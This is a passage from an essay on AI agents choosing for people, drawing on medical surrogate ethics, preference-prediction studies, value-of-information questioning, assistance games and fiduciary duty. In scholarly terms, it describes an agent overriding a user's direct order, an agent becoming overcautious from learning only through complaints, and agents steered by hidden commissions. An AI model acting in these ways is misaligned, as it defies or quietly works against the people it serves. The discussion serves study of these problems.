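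A second objection is that even an accurate prediction might not respect a patient's autonomy. Suppose a model learns that people who order Chinese food and watch horror films tend to refuse life support. It might correctly predict that a patient would refuse, but her tastes in food and film are not her reasons for refusing. Earp and colleagues answer that a personalised model could identify a patient's actual reasons. It might find an old email in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he could not communicate, as happened to a friend's father after a stroke. His family could then judge how much the email should count.

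Funer and Hempeler think a gap would remain between a predicted preference and a patient's decision. They cite the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argue that writing an advance directive, a document telling doctors how a person wants to be treated, is a decision as well as evidence of a preference. A prediction cannot turn a preference into a decision, just as it could not give a neighbour permission to take Mara's car. Funer and Hempeler still see a use for predictors when a patient has left no instructions.

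### Why no test can be complete

Earp and colleagues concede that nobody can fully validate a predictor. There may be no record of what the patient thought, and the patient cannot confirm the prediction. If doctors withhold treatment and the patient dies, nobody can ask them afterwards. Patients who recover may answer differently than they would have before, perhaps because the illness changed them.

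These problems affect relatives' guesses as much as a computer's, so Earp and colleagues recommend comparing the available methods. Researchers could give relatives and computers the same scenarios and see which better predicts what competent people say. They could also use earlier data from patients who are about to lose capacity to predict what they will say shortly before the loss, and again if they recover.

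This is sensible, since somebody has to decide for these patients anyway. But the method that best predicts forecasts may not be the one that best predicts real decisions. With the error rates in the earlier example, a method that matches 75% of forecasts could be worse at predicting real decisions than one that matches 68%.

The proposed tests are also a poor measure of what Earp and colleagues want a predictor to do. They say it should find the treatment that fits a patient's deeper values, even if fear or weakness of will would have led the patient to refuse it. Suppose someone who is terrified of needles says in a study that they would refuse an injection. A predictor that sets the fear aside and recommends the injection might be doing what Earp and colleagues want, but the researchers would score its recommendation as wrong.

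### Quotations instead of predictions

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor fails whether or not the patient's messages express a relevant view. If they do, the family would do better to read them in context. If they do not, the model will rely on patterns from other people, and its prediction may sound just as confident.

Marchegiani imagines Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralysed for life if she survived. For years Alice belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralysed people, and she often repeated this view. Recently she told a close friend about doubts that she hid from her family. A model trained on all her messages would probably reproduce the older view because it appears more often in them.

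Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that finds and shows Alice's exact words for and against life support, with the date, context and source of each message. Her family and doctors would then weigh the evidence. Marchegiani admits that this threatens privacy more, since a search might reveal an affair or a friend's secrets. He suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could review the results first.

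The argument is strong when a patient has discussed the question directly, but weaker when the evidence is personal but scattered. Over the years, a patient might have turned down several treatments that would have made them less independent, without ever saying why. No single message would settle the question, although the pattern might be informative. A search tool could list those decisions, but somebody would still have to interpret them, and relatives wrongly predict patients' treatment choices about a third of the time.

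Retrieval also depends on someone being available to read the results. If Mara's agent has an hour to answer a landlord and cannot reach her, it can find her old complaints about noise, but it has to decide itself how much they matter.

### The life a patient endorsed

Phillips and Wendler interpret substituted judgement differently. On their "endorsed life" approach, a surrogate should choose the option that best promotes the life the patient valued, including the effect the patient wanted to have on other people. On this view, asking what the patient would have chosen is only a rule of thumb for finding that option, though usually a good one.

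They give the example of an unconscious patient who always avoided needles and now needs intravenous antibiotics. If she avoided needles because of a religious belief that injections violate something sacred, her surrogate has a strong reason to refuse the antibiotics. If she avoided them out of a fear that she regretted and considered baseless, the surrogate has no reason to act on that fear now that she is unconscious. Her record of refused injections could be the same in both cases.

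Another patient loved his family, but the stress of medical decisions often made him angry, and he then ignored their interests. Afterwards he always apologised and said how much they mattered to him. A surrogate who copied his decisions would also ignore his family's interests. Under the endorsed life approach, the surrogate should consider those interests, because his apologies are better evidence of what he valued than his decisions.

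This approach also allows for the fact that a person's values often do not favour any one option. Someone may have five favourite restaurants, and the life they want does not determine which one they go to on Friday. Phillips and Wendler see no value in predicting which socks an unconscious patient would have picked. An AI agent handling everyday tasks could similarly choose any of the five restaurants without trying to match the person's own arbitrary pick.

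But a surrogate still has to work out what the patient valued, and people can be wrong about what they value, as Emily was about her doctorate.

### When a correct answer counts for less

*Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths* (Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson, 2025) discusses the philosopher Daniel Brudney's question of how much it should matter what a patient would choose, even when everyone knows what that choice would be. Brudney compares two Jehovah's Witnesses who would both refuse a blood transfusion. One has been devout for many years. The other converted recently, is not especially devout and has belonged to several other faiths.

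A perfect predictor would give the same answer for the devout patient and the recent convert. Brudney thinks that answer should nearly settle the matter for the devout patient but may carry relatively little weight for the convert. The answer's weight depends on how stable the patient's values were, how consistent they were with one another, how far the patient endorsed them on reflection, and how committed the patient was to them.

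Doctors could misuse these criteria to dismiss refusals they disagree with. A competent convert can refuse a transfusion without proving how devout they are, and it would be troubling if doctors could question their faith once they lost consciousness. But as Brudney points out, a match rate doesn't show whether a choice matters to the person. An agent may be almost certain what Mara would choose without knowing whether she cares about the choice or is just following a habit she would happily drop.

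Moore and colleagues also wonder whether there is moral value in a family struggling with the question together, even if they cannot answer it accurately. An agent that works out an answer by itself would not provide this.

### What carries over to everyday agents

Partners who have lived together for decades often misjudge each other's wishes, so an agent with a long record of someone's life may still mispredict an important choice.

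*Redistributing Voice and Responsibility* (2026) argues that the legitimacy of AI agents in care planning depends less on how well they predict than on whether it remains clear who makes the final decision. Mara likewise needs to know which replies her agent will send without asking her, even if it predicts them well.

The largest difference is that an agent can ask most users later. If Mara's agent books a restaurant she dislikes, she can say so the next day, and the agent can choose better next time. Everyday choices are also usually smaller and easier to reverse than a decision to withdraw life support, so it is acceptable for an agent to make some mistakes and learn from them.

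But later approval is a limited test, because what the agent did can influence it. As with the posting abroad, people may come to like whatever they end up with. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to decide whether each of 200 users goes to the coast or the mountains, and 90% of each group say afterwards that they are glad they went. That approval rate would suggest that the agent understood its users, although it knew nothing about them. The way an agent reports its choice could also affect approval. Mara might approve of a cheaper flight if the agent told her it had saved her £30, but object if it mentioned the longer walk to the gate instead.

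Users also learn more about the options an agent takes than about those it turns down. Mara will complain if the agent accepts a noisy flat, but she may never find out that it declined one she would have loved. An agent that learns only from complaints could therefore become too cautious. The problem is more extreme in hospitals, which can ask surviving patients whether they are glad they were treated but cannot ask those who died without treatment.

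The agent could avoid some of this influence by asking before it reveals what it did. When Mara lands, it could show her the landlord's email and ask what she would have wanted, without saying whether it had accepted. She would then judge the flat without knowing it was already hers.

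## What an agent can use besides the record

When Mara lands and answers, her agent gets information that was not in her log. The agent can also use written instructions, limits she sets, and the standards that apply to lawyers and trustees.

### Written instructions

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared instructions with past choices. They had 267 Americans choose between 13 pairs of lotteries and then write a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. The participants could look at their 13 choices while they wrote, and they had a reason to write well because the agent's decisions could determine their bonus. They then made 13 new choices, which Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict from different information:

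| What the agent received | Match rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| Two easy choices | 68% |
| The person's own prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

Two of a person's choices were enough to predict them as well as the prompt they wrote, if the choices were not easy. AI-written prompts did about as well as the choices, so the information could be put into words, but people had trouble doing it. Their prompts averaged 239 characters, while the AI's averaged 1,546. People were also poor judges of which method suited them. When one of the two agents predicted a participant better, the participant chose it to act for them 56% of the time, which is not significantly better than chance.

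Ellis and Huang scored both choices and instructions by how well they predicted further choices, so these results do not show that an agent should follow choices over instructions. Some of their lotteries tested a well-known inconsistency. A person might take a certain $30 over an 80% chance of $40, but then take a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with every probability divided by four, so expected utility theory requires the same preference in both. Suppose this person writes the prompt "go for the higher average payout" and later takes a certain $30 again, contrary to what the prompt predicts. The prompt may have been a bad description of what the person wanted, or the person may have wanted the agent to avoid a habit they disliked, but the match rate counts both cases as failures.

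Prompts lost more accuracy than choices among people who showed more of these patterns. Ellis and Huang suggest that such people have preferences that are harder to describe. That is plausible, but the same result would appear if some of them had described a rule they endorsed but did not follow. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when statements and choices diverge, for example because immediate rewards tempt the person.

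An instruction is most useful when it contains information that the person's past choices do not. Mara's agent would learn something about her plans from "No takeaways unless I get home after nine" that it could not learn from 20 takeaway orders. But people leave things out of instructions. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington may get one with an extremely long layover because they did not think to rule that out.

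Somebody also has to decide whether an agent should follow a person's instructions or their past choices when the two conflict. Ellis and Huang gave some agents both. When the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Unless the developer settles the question, the answer may depend on which company's model the agent uses.

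### When to ask

An agent that notices the long layover can ask about it. A sensible rule is to ask when the expected loss from acting on its best guess is greater than the burden of the interruption. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) give a general version in *Value of Information*, where the agent estimates how much better things would turn out on average if it had the answer than if it acted now, and asks when that improvement outweighs the burden of the question.

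Suppose Mara's agent has read airline B's terms and knows that its fare includes a bag. It thinks there is a 60% chance that flying with A is worth £40 more to her and a 40% chance that she books A only because of her false belief about bags. A still costs £30 more. Compared with booking B:

| | She likes A (60%) | She is wrong about bags (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book A | +£10 | −£30 | −£6 |
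| Book B | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| Ask, then book | +£10 | £0 | +£6, less the cost of asking |

If the agent cannot ask, it should book B, even though she probably likes A. The answer is worth £6, so the agent should ask if interrupting her costs less than that. If the answer also covers her next 12 flights, it is worth £72.

When an agent decides whether to ask the user a question, the cost of a mistake matters more than how sure the agent is. If it is 99% sure about a lease and a mistake would cost £3,000, the expected loss is £30. If it has no idea which of two sandwiches the user wants and a mistake would cost £1, the expected loss is 50p. If an interruption costs the user £2, the agent should ask about the lease and guess the sandwich. Dong and colleagues tested their method on tasks that included predicting a user's next flight from five earlier choices. The method matched or beat the best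 rules based on confidence or a fixed number of questions in 18 of 20 comparisons, and it needed no tuning for each task.

The wording of a question can matter as much as the decision to ask it. If Mara wrongly thinks that B doesn't include a bag, she would answer A to "A or B?" Asking "B includes a bag too, so is A still worth £30 more?" would give her the fact she lacked. *CAPTURE* (2026) allows for unreliable answers in choices between two options. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1, the agent should ask when its own chance of error exceeds the loss from asking plus the chance that the answer is wrong. With a loss of 0.10 from asking and a 5% chance of a wrong answer, it should ask when it is more than 15% likely to be wrong itself. The proof assumes that answers are equally reliable in every situation, but Mara's would be least reliable where she has the facts wrong.

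Asking less can also work better when mistakes are easy for the user to correct. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares asking with acting and waiting for a complaint. When simulated users could correct its answers, it asked fewer questions and needed less help from them overall. In cooking tasks, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, while a model trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many. Ordinary reasoning models tended to ask less as they spent more effort on a problem. Real users may be harder to please than simulated ones, and they may not notice some mistakes, such as a wrong flight, as readily as a wrong ingredient.

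Sometimes the agent can find the answer itself. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, study one person who oversees several agents, so every question delays the others. Searching the person's files spares them an interruption, but each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in Mara's files, and that a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success, but if the first two fail, the third has only a 10% chance.

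An agent with other work to do may also do better by asking early, because the person can answer while the agent keeps working. Mara's agent could ask about the airline before it compares hotels.

### Treating choices as evidence of a goal

An agent also learns from what people do unprompted. Assistance games are a formal model of an agent that treats a person's behaviour as evidence of their goals rather than something to copy. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) defines an assistance game as one in which a person and a machine receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on. Because they share the reward, both have a reason to help the machine learn this. The machine starts with a probability for each possible goal and updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule after each of the person's actions, as Evans and colleagues' program did for the two people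 looking for lunch. It then chooses the action with the best expected result given its uncertainty, which may be to help, wait or ask.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant this way to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, without telling it which of more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible structures the person wanted. If the assistant built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks. A clone of the person would instead try to predict which block they would break next. With a simulated builder, the assistant reduced the builder's actions from about 200 to 158, and together they finished more of the house. Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the assistant and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

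Everything depends on how likely the machine takes each action to be under each goal, which amounts to a model of the person. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out that what a machine infers from one action depends on the person's whole way of acting. Mara ordered takeaways on 20 evenings and cooked on 10. Suppose her agent starts out thinking it equally likely that she would rather cook or rather order:

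| The agent's model of Mara | What it infers from the 30 evenings |
|---|---|
| She does what she would rather do 80% of the time | She would rather order, by about a million to 1 |
| If she would rather cook, she still orders on two thirds of evenings; if she would rather order, she orders on 90% | She would rather cook, by about 420 to 1 |

Both agents began undecided about the goal, and both are now nearly certain. Their initial uncertainty did not help, because neither agent doubted its model. To choose between the models, an agent would need other evidence, such as her plans or her answers.

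Early solutions also assumed that the person acts optimally. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) relaxed this assumption, but its method still needs a rule connecting the person's choices to how good each option is for them.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) raises an objection similar to the one Infante and colleagues made to purified preferences. A machine may be unsure which goals a person has and still assume that they form a single consistent set.

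A bad model can even lead an agent to ignore a direct order. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove that a machine with a correct model of a person does better by acting on the preferences behind their orders than by always obeying, unless the person never gives a wrong order. But suppose the agent's model of Mara covers only fares and luggage, and assumes that she likes to pay less. When she tells it to book A, nothing in the model could justify the order, so the agent treats it as a mistake and books B, though she may want A because her sister is on that flight. Milli and colleagues conclude that machines should lean towards obedience for now. They also suggest that a machine using a common method of estimating preferences should nearly always follow a person's first order, so if it is about to refuse one, its model has probably left something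 out.

### Loyalty and care

The legal duties of a fiduciary, such as a trustee, can guide an agent without requiring it to predict the client. The duty of loyalty requires a fiduciary to act for the client's benefit. The duty of care, as Benthall and Shekman explain, requires the fiduciary to be well informed before deciding and to prevent foreseeable harm. Erickson (2026) writes in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that no such duties currently apply to conversational AI and argues that they should.

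Suppose airline A pays the agent's maker a commission. An agent that booked A for this reason would match all 12 of Mara's past bookings, so testing its match rate would not reveal the motive. Loyalty requires the agent not to do this, or at least to tell her about the commission. The risk is realistic. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) describes how companies give their models instructions that users do not see and that take priority over the user's own. A careful agent would also catch the other problem with her flights, because it would read B's baggage terms before the thirteenth booking.

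Neither duty specifies what is good for Mara. Under one interpretation of loyalty, the fiduciary follows the client's directions. Under the other, which Benthall and Shekman favour for AI, the fiduciary uses its own judgement to serve the client's interests, because nobody can give complete instructions to a complicated system. Few people would object when an email provider does this by keeping deleted messages for a while in case the user deleted one by accident.

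The same discretion could let an agent interfere a good deal. Benthall and Shekman discuss the idea that a fiduciary should be more patient than its client. An AI could learn what someone values and then recommend what a more patient person with those values would do. That might suit Mara, if she regrets her takeaways. But an agent that did this for Tom would give his future health and savings more weight than he does and steer him away from dinners he is happy with.

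Fixed standards for what serves a person's interests have a similar drawback. American trustees must invest according to modern portfolio theory, so they don't have to work out what each client wants. A trustee might therefore have no duty to avoid companies that a client objects to for political reasons.

Erickson considers the worry that a fiduciary AI would refuse a user who asks for the best vape. He replies that a fiduciary is an adviser, not a moral authority, so it could warn the user and still answer. It should refuse only egregious requests, considering how severe and likely the harm is and whether it falls on other people. This is a good answer for a chatbot, but a surrogate agent has fewer options, because at seven in the evening it must either order Tom's dinner or not. It could tell him once what the takeaways cost him each month, then do as he asks.

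### Which decisions people hand over

A person can also limit what the agent decides. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults on how much of a task they would want an AI to do if it could do all of it. Each person rated nine of 45 tasks, one from each of nine areas of life, on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all).

| Area | Average | Wanted AI to do all of it | Wanted AI to do none of it |
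|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21% | 10% |
| Communication | 2.37 | 25% | – |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17% | 19% |
| Physical health | 1.95 | 10% | – |
| Mental health | 1.51 | 10% | 32% |

People wanted more automation if they trusted the AI, had used AI for the task before or expected to save money. They wanted less if they worried that life would become less fulfilling. Privacy worries made no measurable difference once Wheeler and colleagues accounted for the other factors.

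The high score for communication seems to conflict with the experiments in which people thought less of senders who used AI. Wheeler and colleagues asked the people whose effort AI would save, and a recipient like Ben might have answered differently. Their sample was also inclined to favour AI, since everyone in it had used AI before and 62% viewed it positively.

In their written answers, many participants divided a task into parts. One wanted an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy and see it as a common preference. About two thirds of the written answers asked for help or collaboration, but only 9% explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override, so the evidence that people insist on the final say is weaker.

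For a single user, these averages are at best a starting point. Mara can say that her agent may search for flats, arrange viewings and draft replies, but may not sign anything. Limits also have drawbacks. If every step needs approval, she will start tapping "yes" without reading. And a rule against signing would lose her the flat if the landlord's one-hour deadline passed while she was on a plane, unless she had also told the agent what to do when it could not reach her.

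### Matching the information to the gap

What an agent should look for depends on why the record falls short:

| Gap in the record | Mara's case | What narrows it | What may remain open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | She pays £30 more for airline A | The fare terms, and a question that mentions them | Whether she likes A or books it from habit |
| Weak will | She plans to cook and orders a takeaway | Her plans, her view the next day, and whether she would pay to block the app | Which of her conflicting judgements should count |
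| Wrong cue | The agent answers only starred emails | Her decisions on a few unstarred ones | Reasons that never reach the agent, such as phone calls |
| Novelty | Her employer offers a three-month posting | Her own decision | How the posting would change her |
| Changed meaning | The agent could apologise to Ben | Her instructions about what to leave to her, and how Ben would take it | Whether Ben would mind if expectations changed |
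| Missing fact | A landlord wants an answer while she is flying | An instruction that sets the decision conditions and a fallback | Cases the instruction did not foresee |

Much of an agent's work requires none of this. If Mara takes the 8:10 train every weekday and always picks a window seat, the agent can book the next one from her log. It has seen the choice many times, a wrong seat would matter little, and she can change it. If the agent is 95% sure and a mistake would cost her £2, the expected loss is 10p, which is less than the value of the time she would spend answering a question.

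The agent still has to check whether the choice she faces has changed. Her flights were frequent and fairly cheap too, and copying them was reasonable until the agent read airline B's terms. A new timetable, a broken leg or a colleague travelling with her could likewise make it unreasonable to copy her choice of a window seat.
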